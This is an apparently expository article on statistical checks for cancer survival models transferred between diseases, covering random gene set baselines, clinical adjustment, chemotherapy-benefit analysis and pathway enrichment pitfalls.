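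Cell division explains less in TCGA. Shimoni applied the same adjustment, and the effect disappeared in liver and pancreatic cancer, but in clear cell kidney cancer 68% of random sets still separated the patients. He suggests that many datasets contain hidden subclasses of disease. If two subclasses differ in the activity of thousands of genes, almost any random set will separate them, and if they also differ in survival, the set will appear prognostic. This would explain why combining two kinds of glioma raised the share of random sets that appeared prognostic to 99%. It could also explain the seven datasets with unusually few significant results, if random sets there kept separating subclasses with the same survival.

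To test whether hidden subclasses explain the effect, Shimoni clustered the patients by gene activity and repeated the analysis within each cluster. The effect disappeared in 65 of 106 clusters, but it also disappeared in 32 of 106 random subsamples of the same sizes. Having fewer patients could therefore account for about half of the 65 cases. Hidden subclasses plausibly explain part of the effect, but this experiment does not show that they explain most of it.

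Maghsoudi, Aghdam and Eslahchi (2023), in *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers*, looked for small groups of genes responsible for the association. Adjusting for these genes removed it in eight of the 17 affected cancers and reduced it in the other nine. But they found the genes by starting from random sets that already predicted survival in the same patients, so it isn't surprising that adjusting for them weakened the association.

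### Does testing in a second cohort solve the problem?

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues that Venet and colleagues made random signatures look too successful because they counted a survival difference in either direction, whereas a real signature predicts which group will do worse. The hazard ratios for the three unrelated signatures were also modest, between 1.8 and 2.4, and came from a single cohort. On this view, random signatures would fail in other cohorts.

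A comparison with random signatures should take direction into account. Whether testing in a second cohort rules out random signatures depends on the cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports testing more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 were significant in all of the first three cohorts, and none of those remained significant in a fourth.

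In clear cell kidney cancer, testing in a second cohort rules out far fewer random gene sets. When Shimoni divided those patients into random halves, an average of 71% of random sets were significant in each half and 52% in both. A transferred model that reaches significance in two kidney cohorts could therefore still be no better than a typical random gene set.

### Comparing the transferred model with random ones

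The random-signature baseline replaces the question "do the groups differ?" with "do they differ more than groups formed without the trained model?" *A Simple but Highly Effective Approach to Evaluate the Prognostic Performance* sets out the basic version, which compares a signature with random gene sets of the same size. For a frozen transfer, the procedure might be:

1. Fix the patients, endpoint, statistic and share of patients in the high-risk group, and use them for every comparison.
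2. Draw 999 random gene sets and calculate a score from each. Use outcomes in the source disease to decide which end of the score means high risk, so that the random scores, like the model, have a direction before anyone sees the target outcomes.
3. Create 999 untrained copies of the network with the same structure and inputs but random weights, and set their directions in the same way.
4. Cluster the raw target data into the same number of groups without using outcomes.
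5. Count how many random scores separate patients in the predicted direction at least as well as the model does, and calculate the p-value with the permutation formula.

Comparing the model with a baseline of random gene sets shows whether the choice of genes mattered. This is less useful for a model with thousands of genes, because very large random sets nearly all pick up the same dominant signal. Untrained networks show whether training added anything beyond the inputs and the structure of the network. For a slide model, researchers would keep the pretrained image network and randomise only the part that learned from survival data. Clustering shows whether the target data contain obvious groups that can be found without the source disease.

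A model should beat the strongest baseline it is compared with. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) applied this rule to a different problem by comparing each result with the highest of the 95th percentiles from several kinds of random control.

In the invented kidney cohort, the frozen model's log-rank statistic was 15.4. Suppose the baselines give these results:

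| Baseline | Median statistic | 95th percentile | Number reaching 15.4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets of 64 genes | 8.7 | 19.8 | 139 of 999 | 0.14 |
| Untrained networks | 6.4 | 16.9 | 69 of 999 | 0.07 |
| Clustering of the raw data | 12.1 (one result) | – | – | – |

The model's risk groups differ in survival, with an ordinary p-value of 0.0001, but one random gene set in seven separated the patients at least as well, so the result doesn't show that training on breast cancer helped. Clustering, which used no breast cancer data, separated them almost as well as the model. A statistic of this size typically varies by seven or eight from one sample of patients to another, so the model's lead of 3.3 is weak evidence that it separates patients better than clustering does. Researchers could compare the two properly by resampling the patients many times and calculating both statistics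 in each sample.

Whether a gene signature appears to outperform random gene sets can depend on the statistic used. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested a 12-gene signature that an AI system, KOSMOS, had proposed for predicting the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, the signature had a hazard ratio of 2.46 (p = 0.007) and a C-index of 0.613. Among 5,000 random sets of 12 genes, only 1.7% had a C-index at least as high, but 37% had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1.

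Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the signature's effect is not unusually large, but their result could also come from the units they used. They calculated the hazard ratio per unit of average gene activity, so a gene set whose average barely varies between patients can have a huge hazard ratio and still rank patients poorly. Dividing each set's scores by their standard deviation would make the hazard ratios comparable. The C-index avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

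A score that predicts survival no better than random genes or simple clustering can still be useful to doctors. Venet and colleagues point out that a marker can predict outcome accurately without revealing anything about the mechanism of the disease. But a hospital would have no reason to prefer the transferred model, and the model's success would not be evidence that breast and kidney cancer share the biology it learned. Researchers who can choose the target disease would learn more by testing the model on one where random genes usually fail to predict survival, such as ovarian or colon cancer.

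## Testing for prognostic value beyond stage, grade and age, and for treatment benefit

A transferred score can separate patients by survival, and do so better than random genes, yet add no prognostic information to the patient's age and the tumour's stage and grade, which predict survival in most cancers. If the high-risk group consists mostly of patients with advanced tumours, the score may be little more than an indirect measure of stage. According to *Added predictive value of omics data*, a molecular score is relevant to clinical practice only if it improves on predictions from established clinical factors, unless it is cheaper or faster to obtain. That exception rarely applies to a transferred model, because age, stage and grade are usually in the patient's record already.

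### How a hazard ratio of 3 can shrink to 1.25

Suppose a frozen breast cancer model divides about 490 kidney cancer patients into two risk groups, and a hospital follows them for up to five years.

| Stage | Group | Patient-years of follow-up | Deaths | Deaths per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low risk | 800 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Early | High risk | 240 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Advanced | Low risk | 200 | 24 | 12.0 |
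| Advanced | High risk | 760 | 114 | 15.0 |
| Both | Low risk | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Both | High risk | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0 |

Without adjustment, the hazard ratio is 12/4 = 3 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.3). But patients with advanced tumours account for 76% of the follow-up in the high-risk group and 20% in the low-risk group. The ratio is 1.25 both for early tumours (2.5/2.0) and for advanced tumours (15/12), so most of the apparent effect came from stage.

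With several known factors, researchers make the same comparison by fitting two Cox models to the target patients. The first contains only the known factors, and the second adds the frozen score s:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(γ₁ × age + γ₂ × stage + γ₃ × grade + βs).

The model that produces the score s doesn't change, and the researchers estimate only how much weight s should get alongside the other factors. The adjusted hazard ratio, exp(β), compares patients who differ by one unit in s but have the same age, stage and grade. In the invented cohort, where stage is the only known factor, the hazard ratio adjusted for stage alone is 1.25 (0.84 to 1.86).

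The likelihood-ratio test checks whether adding the score improves the model's fit by more than chance would explain. Its statistic is 2 × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀), where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-likelihoods of the models without and with the score. If the score adds nothing, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If we assume constant death rates, the statistic for the invented score is 42 when the score is tested alone but only 1.2 once stage is in the model (p = 0.26).

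The change in C-index shows how much the ranking of patients improves. In the example, the C-index is about 0.62 for the score alone, 0.69 for stage alone and 0.70 for both together.

These measures can disagree, as they did for a gene-activity score in *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score Associated with Colorectal Cancer*. The score was developed in colorectal cancer, so this was not a transfer to a different disease. After adjustment for stage, age, sex and tumour site, each standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a hazard ratio for progression of 1.25 (1.06 to 1.47), and the likelihood-ratio test gave p = 0.008. But adding the score raised the C-index only from 0.699 to 0.711, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero (−0.004 to 0.028). The score was therefore associated with progression independently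 of stage, but it would barely change how a doctor ranks patients. Decision curves can show whether such a small gain would improve decisions.

The result also depends on how well the clinical model uses the known factors. *A plea for taking all available clinical information into account* (Volkmann, De Bin and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers who combine molecular and clinical data have often not built the clinical part properly. For example, if a clinical model records only whether patients are over 65, it treats a 66-year-old and an 85-year-old alike. A score that tracks age would then appear to add information that the hospital already had. Researchers should also calculate the gain in C-index in patients whose data were not used to estimate the weights, so that overfitting does not inflate it.

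Testing whether a score adds prognostic value beyond stage, grade and age requires data with more deaths than testing whether it separates patients by survival. If these factors explain a share R² of the variation in the score, the required number of deaths is multiplied by 1/(1 − R²). Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 between two equal-sized groups requires about 66 deaths without adjustment, but about 132 if age, stage and grade explain half of the variation.

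### A simple model fitted on the target disease

A hospital with enough outcome data to test a frozen model can usually also fit a simple model, with three or four clinical variables, to its own patients. If the simple model ranks patients just as well, and adding the frozen model's score doesn't improve it, the hospital has no reason to use the frozen model.

Simple models can outperform much larger ones. McGough and colleagues compared their large models with one that used nine variables, including age, smoking, stage at diagnosis and a doctor's rating of the patient's general fitness. In kidney cancer (648 patients), the simple model had a C-index of 0.67 (0.61 to 0.77). The model with more than 2,000 variables had a C-index of 0.48 when trained on kidney cancer alone and 0.55 when trained on all 16 cancers. Both large models were trained on data that included kidney cancer patients, an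 advantage that a frozen model would lack.

Kidney cancer was an extreme case. In breast cancer, which had a much larger cohort, the large model trained on that disease did better than the simple one (0.66 against 0.60). It is hard to predict which kind of model will do better, so a transfer study should report results for the simple model, the frozen score and the two combined. A frozen score that ranks patients less well than the simple model can still be useful if the combination does better than either alone.

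### CTX, a breast cancer model run on 16 other cancers

Biswas and colleagues call their breast cancer model CTX. Ataraxis, the company behind CTX, already offers it as a test for breast cancer patients, and 14 of the researchers hold equity in the company.

CTX processes a slide with an image network that was trained without outcome data and then frozen. It combines the network's output with the patient's age, tumour stage, lymph node stage, hormone-receptor and HER2 status, and type of breast cancer. The last clinical input is an "AI genomic risk" score, which is a helper model's estimate of the result of a 21-gene recurrence test, made without molecular testing.

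The final part of CTX has two branches. One predicts the chance that the cancer will return within five years with hormone therapy alone, and the other predicts it with hormone therapy plus chemotherapy. The first prediction is the baseline risk, and the difference between the two is the predicted benefit of chemotherapy. Each branch learned only from patients who had received its treatment, and the two groups differed. Training therefore included a penalty that pushes the model to represent both groups similarly, so that each branch can predict more reliably for patients who received the other treatment.

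In breast cancer, CTX added prognostic information beyond age, tumour stage and lymph node stage. Among 1,994 patients from five cohorts not used for training, its AUC for recurrence within five years was 0.71 (0.66 to 0.76). After adjustment for those three factors, the hazard ratio was 2.02 (1.44 to 2.83) per unit of log-transformed risk. The adjustment did not include grade, which pathologists judge from the same kind of slide that the model uses, so part of the remaining effect may reflect grade.

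The researchers did not repeat this adjustment in the other cancers. For each of the 16, they fitted a Cox model for death from any cause within five years, with the baseline risk from CTX as the only variable. Higher predicted risk was associated with shorter survival in 11 cancers. The association was strongest in cancers of the womb lining, colon, lung, and head and neck, and weakest in brain tumours. The researchers' description suggests that all 11 associations were significant at the 5% level. If so, chance is not a plausible explanation, because a score with no prognostic value would produce, on average, fewer than one such result among 16 cancers.

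The association is harder to interpret because Biswas and colleagues do not state which clinical variables they gave the model for the other cancers. If they supplied age and stage, these could account for much of the result. They may instead have left the clinical inputs blank, as they did when training the helper model on cancers other than breast, because most of the inputs are specific to breast cancer or are defined differently in each disease. The prediction would then have come mainly from the slide, but a slide also shows features that determine grade, so the result would still need adjustment for grade.

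The researchers first trained the helper model on slides and gene activity from 6,870 TCGA patients with 18 types of cancer, then fine-tuned it on breast cancer. The 18 types include every target cancer they name when discussing the transfer. If they used the helper's score as an input, one component of CTX had already learned from target tumours, although not from the patients' survival, and it would not be strictly true that CTX was trained only on breast cancer. TCGA's breast cancer patients were also in the training data, so CTX could have learned to recognise hospitals that supplied slides of both breast cancer and the target cancers.

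Biswas and colleagues could easily run the missing test. They had already collected age, sex, stage, grade and tumour type for the other cancers, wherever TCGA recorded them, to analyse treatment benefit. They could add these variables to each Cox model and report how many of the 11 associations remain. They could also run CTX without the helper's score.

### Why treatment benefit is harder to show

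Researchers test whether a score predicts risk by comparing it with each patient's outcome. Nobody can observe a patient's benefit from chemotherapy, because that would require knowing how the same patient would have fared without it. Researchers therefore have to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and outside a randomised trial, doctors choose who receives treatment.

Suppose doctors give chemotherapy to 80 of 100 patients with advanced tumours and 20 of 100 with early tumours.

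| Patients | Alive at three years with chemotherapy | Alive at three years without |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tumours | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Early tumours | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| All, unweighted | 66% | 78% |
| All, weighted | 75% | 67.5% |

Chemotherapy helps at both stages, but the unweighted comparison makes it look harmful because more of the treated patients had advanced tumours. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each patient by 1 divided by their estimated probability of receiving the treatment they actually received. A treated patient with an early tumour had a 20% chance of chemotherapy and gets a weight of 5, while a treated patient with an advanced tumour had an 80% chance and gets a weight of 1.25. After weighting, half of each treatment group has advanced tumours, and chemotherapy raises survival by 7.5 percentage points.

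Weighting balances only the factors that researchers include. If doctors withheld chemotherapy from frail patients and the records don't mention frailty, chemotherapy will look better than it is. In the breast cancer patients, weighting reduced the average difference between treated and untreated patients from 0.38 to 0.13 standard deviations. But the difference for at least one factor was still 0.28, above the 0.20 that Biswas and colleagues cite as the limit for a negligible imbalance.

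Even a correct estimate of the average benefit does not show that a score identifies who benefits. That requires an interaction test, which checks whether the effect of treatment changes with the score. With C = 1 for patients who received chemotherapy and B = 1 for those in the predicted high-benefit group, the Cox model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁C + β₂B + β₃CB).

The hazard ratio for chemotherapy is exp(β₁) in the low-benefit group and exp(β₁ + β₃) in the high-benefit group. If β₃ is zero, chemotherapy reduces the hazard by the same proportion in both groups.

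In breast cancer, the hazard ratio for recurrence with chemotherapy was 0.42 (0.20 to 0.88) in the high-benefit group and 1.40 (0.77 to 2.57) in the low-benefit group. Biswas and colleagues report an interaction p-value of 0.00008, and 0.002 in a second analysis that used adjustment instead of weighting. The two confidence intervals imply a higher p-value, about 0.01. The evidence for an interaction is therefore reasonably good, but probably not as strong as the smallest p-value suggests.

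Scores from the clinical inputs alone (p = 0.0004) and from the slide alone (p = 0.008) both showed a significant interaction with chemotherapy, and the interaction was stronger for the clinical score. Adding the slide-based score to the clinical one improved the fit (p = 0.01). If CTX ran without most of its clinical inputs in other cancers, it lost the part that was more informative about benefit in breast cancer.

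### Chemotherapy benefit in 14 cancers

For the other cancers, Biswas and colleagues replaced the interaction test with a comparison of restricted mean survival time (RMST), the average time patients survive up to a chosen limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. Here the limit was the median follow-up for each cancer. After weighting, they calculated

ΔRMST = (RMST with chemotherapy − RMST without) in the high-benefit group − (the same difference) in the low-benefit group.

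A positive value means chemotherapy was associated with a larger gain in survival time among the patients CTX predicted would benefit most. The value was positive in 8 of the 14 cancers for which systemic treatment after surgery is routine.

The probability that a fair coin would do at least as well is the number of ways to get 8 or more heads in 14 tosses, divided by the number of possible sequences:

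(3,003 + 2,002 + 1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.40.

The model would have needed 11 correct results out of 14 to bring this below 5%.

Biswas and colleagues expected CTX to do better in the seven of the 14 cancers that are treated with anthracyclines, platinum drugs or taxanes, because it was trained on patients treated mainly with these classes of drug. CTX ordered the benefit correctly in five of the seven (bladder, colon, and head and neck cancer, and two types of lung cancer). Random guessing would get at least five of seven right (21 + 7 + 1)/128 = 23% of the time. The result is therefore not significant at the 5% level, which would have required all seven to be correct.

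The explanation also predicts a contrast between the two sets of cancers, but that contrast is weak too. The totals imply that CTX was right in three of the seven cancers treated with other drugs. If the eight correct results were scattered at random over the 14 cancers, at least five would fall in the expected group about 30% of the time. The researchers had not registered an analysis plan, so nobody can check whether they chose the drug classes before seeing the results. They also list five cancers outside the expected group where the transfer failed, but their totals imply only four.

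Counting correct results ignores the size and certainty of each difference, and Biswas and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the differences in their text. The intervals are likely to be wide. The cohorts used to estimate the weights had 269 to 513 patients, and the high-benefit group was always the top 10% of scores, or about 27 to 51 people. Suppose a cohort has 300 patients, a third of each group received chemotherapy, and survival time up to the limit has a standard deviation of one year. The high-benefit group would then have 10 treated and 20 untreated patients, and ΔRMST would have a standard error of about 0.4 years before any increase from weighting. If the true difference were three months, the estimate would have the right sign only about 73% of the time. A model that worked in every cancer would then get about 10 of 14 right on average, so a result of 8 does not show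 that CTX failed either.

The researchers also replaced the breast cancer cut-off, a predicted benefit of at least two percentage points, with the top 10%. Like a median split, a fixed percentage always produces a "high" group, even in a cancer where chemotherapy helps nobody.

The treatment data could also bias the results. The researchers counted a patient as treated if any TCGA record listed chemotherapy, which could include patients who received it only after their cancer had returned. Counting these patients as treated makes chemotherapy look better because they had to live long enough to receive it, but also worse because they had a recurrence.

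ΔRMST can also make a score that predicts only risk appear to predict benefit. Suppose chemotherapy reduces everyone's death rate by a quarter, and the death rate without it is 30 per 100 patient-years in the high-risk group and 5 in the low-risk group. Over three years, chemotherapy adds an average of 2.4 months of life in the high-risk group and 0.6 months in the low-risk group. ΔRMST is positive (1.8 months), although tumours in both groups are equally sensitive to the drug. An interaction test in a Cox model would correctly give a ratio of 1 between the two groups' hazard ratios for chemotherapy.

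This could easily have happened with CTX, because predicted benefit and predicted risk had a correlation of 0.72 in breast cancer. An absolute gain in survival still helps a doctor decide whom to treat, but it doesn't show that CTX can identify tumours that are sensitive to chemotherapy. A simple risk score based on stage might have ranked patients by benefit just as well.

The researchers' biological explanation is still plausible. Many chemotherapy drugs act mainly on dividing cells, and genes for cell division and DNA repair were more active in breast tumours with a high predicted benefit. Pathologists who did not know the predictions also found dense nests of cancer cells, some of them dividing, in the slide areas linked to high benefit. Tumours with these features in another organ might respond to similar drugs. However, the gene analysis used 348 patients from the training data. The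 areas linked to low benefit were also mostly scar-like tissue and fat with little cancer, so the model may partly measure how much tumour is on the slide.

A convincing test would apply the frozen model to stored slides from a randomised trial of chemotherapy in the target cancer. Because treatment was randomised, researchers would not have to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others. They would fix the cut-off and the test for interaction between score and treatment in advance, and check whether the score predicts benefit better than stage does. They could also include a cancer treated with unrelated drugs, where the biological explanation predicts no interaction.

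Breast cancer researchers have already run such tests. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* evaluated a different slide model in 2,407 patients from TAILORx, a trial that randomised many of its patients to receive chemotherapy or not. Gil Shamai, one of the researchers, told the Technion that the randomised data let them test whether the model predicts benefit and "not just recurrence risk". A commentary in AJMC (2026) describes another model, fixed before testing, that predicted chemotherapy benefit among postmenopausal patients in the NSABP B-20 trial. Biswas and colleagues also cite a companion study of CTX in TAILORx. That study can strengthen the case for CTX in breast cancer but can't show that the predictions hold in colon or lung cancer.

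Such a test needs many deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the 5% level, a trial needs roughly

d = 7.84 / [p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × (ln R)²]

deaths, where p is the share of patients who receive chemotherapy, q is the share in the high-benefit group and R is the hazard ratio for chemotherapy in the high-benefit group divided by that in the low-benefit group. If R is 0.5 and half the patients receive chemotherapy, this gives about 260 deaths when the benefit groups are equal in size, but about 725 when only 10% of patients are in the high-benefit group. Few single trials record that many deaths, so researchers would probably need to pool several trials or analyse the predicted benefit as a continuous score.

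## Checking whether the risk groups make biological sense

After finding that risk groups differ in survival, researchers usually ask how the tumours in each group differ. If a breast cancer model classes some kidney tumours as high-risk and those tumours are dividing quickly, the transfer looks more credible. Biological coherence is this agreement between a model's groups and known disease processes in the target disease.

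Researchers usually identify the genes whose activity differs most between the groups, test whether unusually many of them share a biological pathway, and compare the groups with established subtypes of the disease. In *CMGL*, Fan, Yin and colleagues (2026) did all three for their breast cancer model, looking up each group's 200 most distinctive genes in Gene Ontology (GO) and KEGG, which catalogue genes by function. In kidney cancer, they found that cell-division genes were more active in the cluster with the worst survival, and they matched the clusters to two known subtypes, ccA and ccB.

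The breast cancer part of the check was easy to pass. The model was trained on subtype labels based on gene activity, so genes typical of those subtypes were bound to distinguish its groups. The researchers matched four of the five groups to subtypes in PAM50, the standard five-subtype scheme. They interpret the fifth, in which genes for breaking down the amino acid tryptophan stood out, as a metabolic subtype outside the scheme. But it may be HER2-enriched, the one PAM50 subtype they had not matched. Comparing the group with the training labels would show whether it is.

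### An enrichment test with numbers

Suppose a study measures 5,000 genes, of which 100 belong to a cell-division pathway. Among the 200 genes that differ most between the risk groups, 10 are in the pathway. A random choice of 200 genes would include 200 × 100/5,000 = 4 on average. The hypergeometric test gives the probability of an overlap of at least k genes by chance:

P(X ≥ k) = sum over i ≥ k of C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n),

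where N is the number of genes in the background, K the number in the pathway, n the number selected, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here the probability is 0.006.

The background should contain only genes that could have been selected. If it instead includes all of the roughly 20,000 human genes, 200 of which belong to the full pathway, the expected overlap falls to 2. The p-value falls to 0.00003, about 180 times smaller, even though the risk groups are the same. Cell-division genes make up 2% of the measured genes but 1% of the genome, so even a random selection from the measured genes would look enriched.

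The p-value also needs correcting for the number of pathways tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported pathways, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank, counting from the smallest. If the researchers tested 1,000 pathways and this one ranked 20th, its adjusted p-value would be 0.006 × 1,000/20, or about 0.3, unless a pathway further down the list had a lower adjusted value. The adjusted value would be about 0.002 with the wrong background and the same rank.

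Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 186 articles that reported enrichment analyses. Of the analyses that used over-representation tests, 95% either used an inappropriate background gene list or did not describe one, and 43% of all analyses did not correct for multiple tests. In seven datasets, the pathways found with a whole-genome background overlapped by only 44% on average with those found with the appropriate background. Fan and colleagues do not state their background, which matters because their data contained only 5,000 genes.

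Software can introduce further errors. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that some tools drop background genes that belong to no listed pathway, which makes enrichment look weaker than it is. When counting tests, some tools also leave out pathways that share no genes with the selected list, which makes the adjusted p-values too small. This second error had a larger effect on lists of fewer than 500 genes, which researchers often use to describe risk groups.

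### Attention maps for slide models

For models that read slides, the equivalent check is an attention map. *GCE-MIL* (2026) describes how the usual design works. The model gives each patch of the slide a score zᵢ and converts the scores into weights,

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all patches).

The model bases its prediction on a weighted average of the features of the slide's patches. Researchers colour each patch by its weight and ask pathologists whether the highlighted areas make biological sense.

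Training adjusts the attention weights to improve the prediction, so high weights do not necessarily mark the evidence for it. The weights are never negative, so an attention map cannot show whether an area raised or lowered the predicted risk. For example, a colorectal cancer model used without retraining might correctly pick out immune cells in a kidney tumour but wrongly lower the predicted risk because of them.

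A map that looks right to a pathologist may come from a wrong prediction. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Histopathology Foundation Models for Ovarian Cancer Subtype Classification* (2024), two pathologists compared maps from two models on ten slides without knowing the models or their predictions. They preferred the newer model's map on four slides, the older model's on three, and neither on three. The newer model had correctly classified all three slides on which they preferred the older model's map.

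Liu and colleagues examined colorectal cancer maps from the model that had transferred best. It highlighted tumour and stroma, as the colorectal model did, along with some tissue that they considered useful and the colorectal model had not highlighted. They did not make the same comparison for models that transferred badly. Those models might also have highlighted tumour and stroma, in which case the maps would not explain why one transfer worked and another failed.

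Deleting the highlighted patches is a better test of whether a model relies on them. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) did this with a model that detects tumours in lymph nodes. Removing the 10% of patches with the highest scores lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing the same number at random lowered it only to 0.961. For a survival model, researchers could measure the fall in the C-index instead.

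Neither test rules out the possibility that the model relies on a shortcut. *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024) altered patches in ways that correlated with the slide's label, to see whether attention maps would reveal them. The maps generally highlighted the relevant areas, but how reliably depended on the type and number of alterations. A hospital's staining signature is harder to spot because it can affect the whole slide.

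### What a biological explanation is useful for

Checking the biology of the risk groups can reveal an artefact that the survival curves don't show. A model trained on breast cancer is built almost entirely on data from women, but many kidney cancer patients are men. If the genes that differ most between the kidney risk groups are on the Y chromosome, the model has mainly sorted patients by sex. If they are genes typical of healthy kidney, the groups may differ in tumour purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample.

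A biological explanation can also suggest why a transfer worked and where it should fail. *RNA sequencing-based cell proliferation analysis across 19 cancers* (Ramaker, Lasseigne and colleagues, 2017) calculated an index of cell division for 6,581 TCGA patients. The index was significantly associated with survival in only seven of the 19 cancers. A model that works by measuring cell division should therefore do better in those seven than in the other 12.

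Ramaker and colleagues also trained survival models on several cancers together. The AUC was 0.651 with all 19 cancers and 0.856 with only the seven, and none of 1,000 random sets of seven cancers reached 0.856. This supports the idea that the seven share a survival pattern, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the researchers had identified them by their link with survival in the same data, and because the AUCs come only from patients with especially short or long survival. The seven-cancer model also separated patients by survival in each of the seven cancers' full cohorts, but those cohorts included its training patients.

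### Why almost any strong split looks biological

Finding cell-division genes in the high-risk group is weak confirmation because the hypergeometric test treats each gene as separate evidence, even though most of these genes are usually more active in the same tumours.

The effect is easiest to calculate for methods that average the scores of all m genes in a pathway. If these genes have an average correlation of ρ with one another and are uncorrelated with other genes, the variance of that average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent genes. With 100 genes and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 10.9. A test with a nominal 5% error rate would then find a difference between two random groups of patients about 55% of the time.

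How much this matters depends on the method. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* shuffled the patient labels in 42 datasets and applied 16 methods. At the 1% level, four methods gave 4.8 to 37.9 times too many false positives. The ordinary enrichment test did much better, with a false positive rate of 2.5% instead of 1%.

An average false-positive rate can hide pathways with much higher rates. Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, compared gene activity across the brain with maps of random numbers. Most pathways were rarely significant, but one that regulates connections between nerve cells was significant for 23% of the random maps in mice. They attribute this largely to genes in the same pathway varying together, as cell-division genes do in tumours.

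Even a perfectly calibrated test would not solve the problem, because a model's risk groups are not random. Tumours of the same type differ from one another, and cell division is one of the main ways they do. In breast cancer, Ramaker and colleagues' index correlated at 0.65 with the first principal component of all gene activity, and in most of the 19 cancers it correlated strongly with one of the first few components. If a model splits patients along such a component, the groups will really differ in cell division, even if the model's training on another cancer contributed nothing.

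In some cancers, published links between individual marker genes and survival provide little evidence that the risk groups make biological sense. Fan and colleagues cite separate studies in which three of their high-risk marker genes, CDK1, BIRC5 and NDC80, predicted poor outcomes in kidney cancer. But Wang, Su and colleagues (2022) found in *Survival-related genes are diversified across cancers* that 7,770 of 17,662 genes (44%) were associated with survival in clear cell kidney cancer, so almost any list of marker genes would include several such genes.

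Researchers also cannot infer how a signature works from the listed functions of its genes. For each of 48 published signatures, Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, removed the signature's genes and, step by step, other genes that shared a biological process with them, then drew random sets of the same size from the remaining genes. For 43 of the 48 signatures, more than 5% of these sets still predicted outcome at every step, and for some signatures more than 80% did. Manjang and colleagues conclude that none of the signatures has a sensible biological meaning. That goes too far, because the expression of genes with different listed functions can still rise and fall with the same process.

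### From random genes to cancer pathways

Maghsoudi and colleagues show how easily cancer pathways can turn up when patients are split into groups with different survival. They first used 50 random genes to divide patients into two halves. They kept the split only if the halves differed in survival (p < 0.05), then selected the 50 genes whose activity differed most between the halves. They divided the patients again with those genes and repeated the process until the list stopped changing.

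The search was run 6,000 times for each cancer. In breast cancer, the random starting sets covered all 18,275 genes, but the searches ended in only 295. The proteins made by these 295 genes had 810 known interactions, compared with 84 expected by chance. The disease most strongly linked to the genes was breast cancer. For most of the 17 cancers, the final sets were enriched for pathways related to that cancer.

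The procedure cannot establish that the final gene sets are truly causal, although Maghsoudi and colleagues describe them that way. It repeatedly selects genes that vary together, and such genes often share a function. Some sets seem to reflect the tissue rather than the cancer. For the two kinds of glioma combined, the disease most strongly linked to the genes was schizophrenia, presumably because many of them are active in the brain.

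Survival separation and pathway enrichment are therefore not independent evidence that a model transfers. Suppose cell-division enrichment would appear in 95% of models that had learned a process common to both diseases, but also in 80% of models that had only found a strong split. Observing enrichment would then raise the odds of a shared process only about 1.2-fold (0.95/0.80). If it appeared in only 10% of the models that had just found a strong split, the odds would rise 9.5-fold.

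### Checks that are harder to pass

If researchers name one pathway and the direction of the difference in the protocol before the analysis, the p-value of 0.006 in the worked example needs no correction for the other 999 pathways. Their prediction should be more specific than faster cell division in the high-risk group, because they could expect that from many models.

**Comparing the enrichment with that of random splits.** Researchers can split the patients using the random gene sets and untrained networks from the survival baseline, then repeat the enrichment test on each split. If 600 of 999 random gene sets show enrichment at least as strong as the model's, the p-value is 601/1,000, or 0.60. Assigning patients to groups at random is a less demanding test. It accounts for correlation between genes, as Fulcher and colleagues recommend, but random groups rarely reflect any real difference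 between tumours.

Other kinds of data can help check whether the risk groups differ biologically. If gene activity suggests that high-risk tumours divide faster, pathologists can check by counting dividing cells under a microscope. DNA methylation would be a less independent check on Fan and colleagues' model, which already uses it to form the groups. Agreement in a second cohort makes a chance result less likely but does not show that the transfer contributed anything. For example, Maghsoudi and colleagues ran their search in three breast cancer cohorts, starting from random genes each time, and the three final sets still shared 37 genes, including the cell-division genes AURKA and AURKB.

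Researchers can add cell division and tumour purity to the Cox model alongside the frozen score. Neither can replace the other, because Ramaker and colleagues found almost no correlation between their index of cell division and two measures of purity (0.10 and −0.07). If the score's hazard ratio falls to about 1 after adjustment for cell division, a hospital could measure cell division directly instead of using the score. If the score is still associated with survival, the reason remains unknown, because most random gene sets also predict survival in clear cell kidney cancer after the same adjustment.

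Researchers can test their biological explanation by predicting a cancer in which the model should fail, then running it there. The cohort needs enough deaths to show that the model works if it does, and a model trained on that cancer should be able to rank the patients by risk. Otherwise, the failure may only mean that the data were poor. The CTX researchers' explanation for chemotherapy benefit implied a contrast between drug classes, but the contrast they found was weak.

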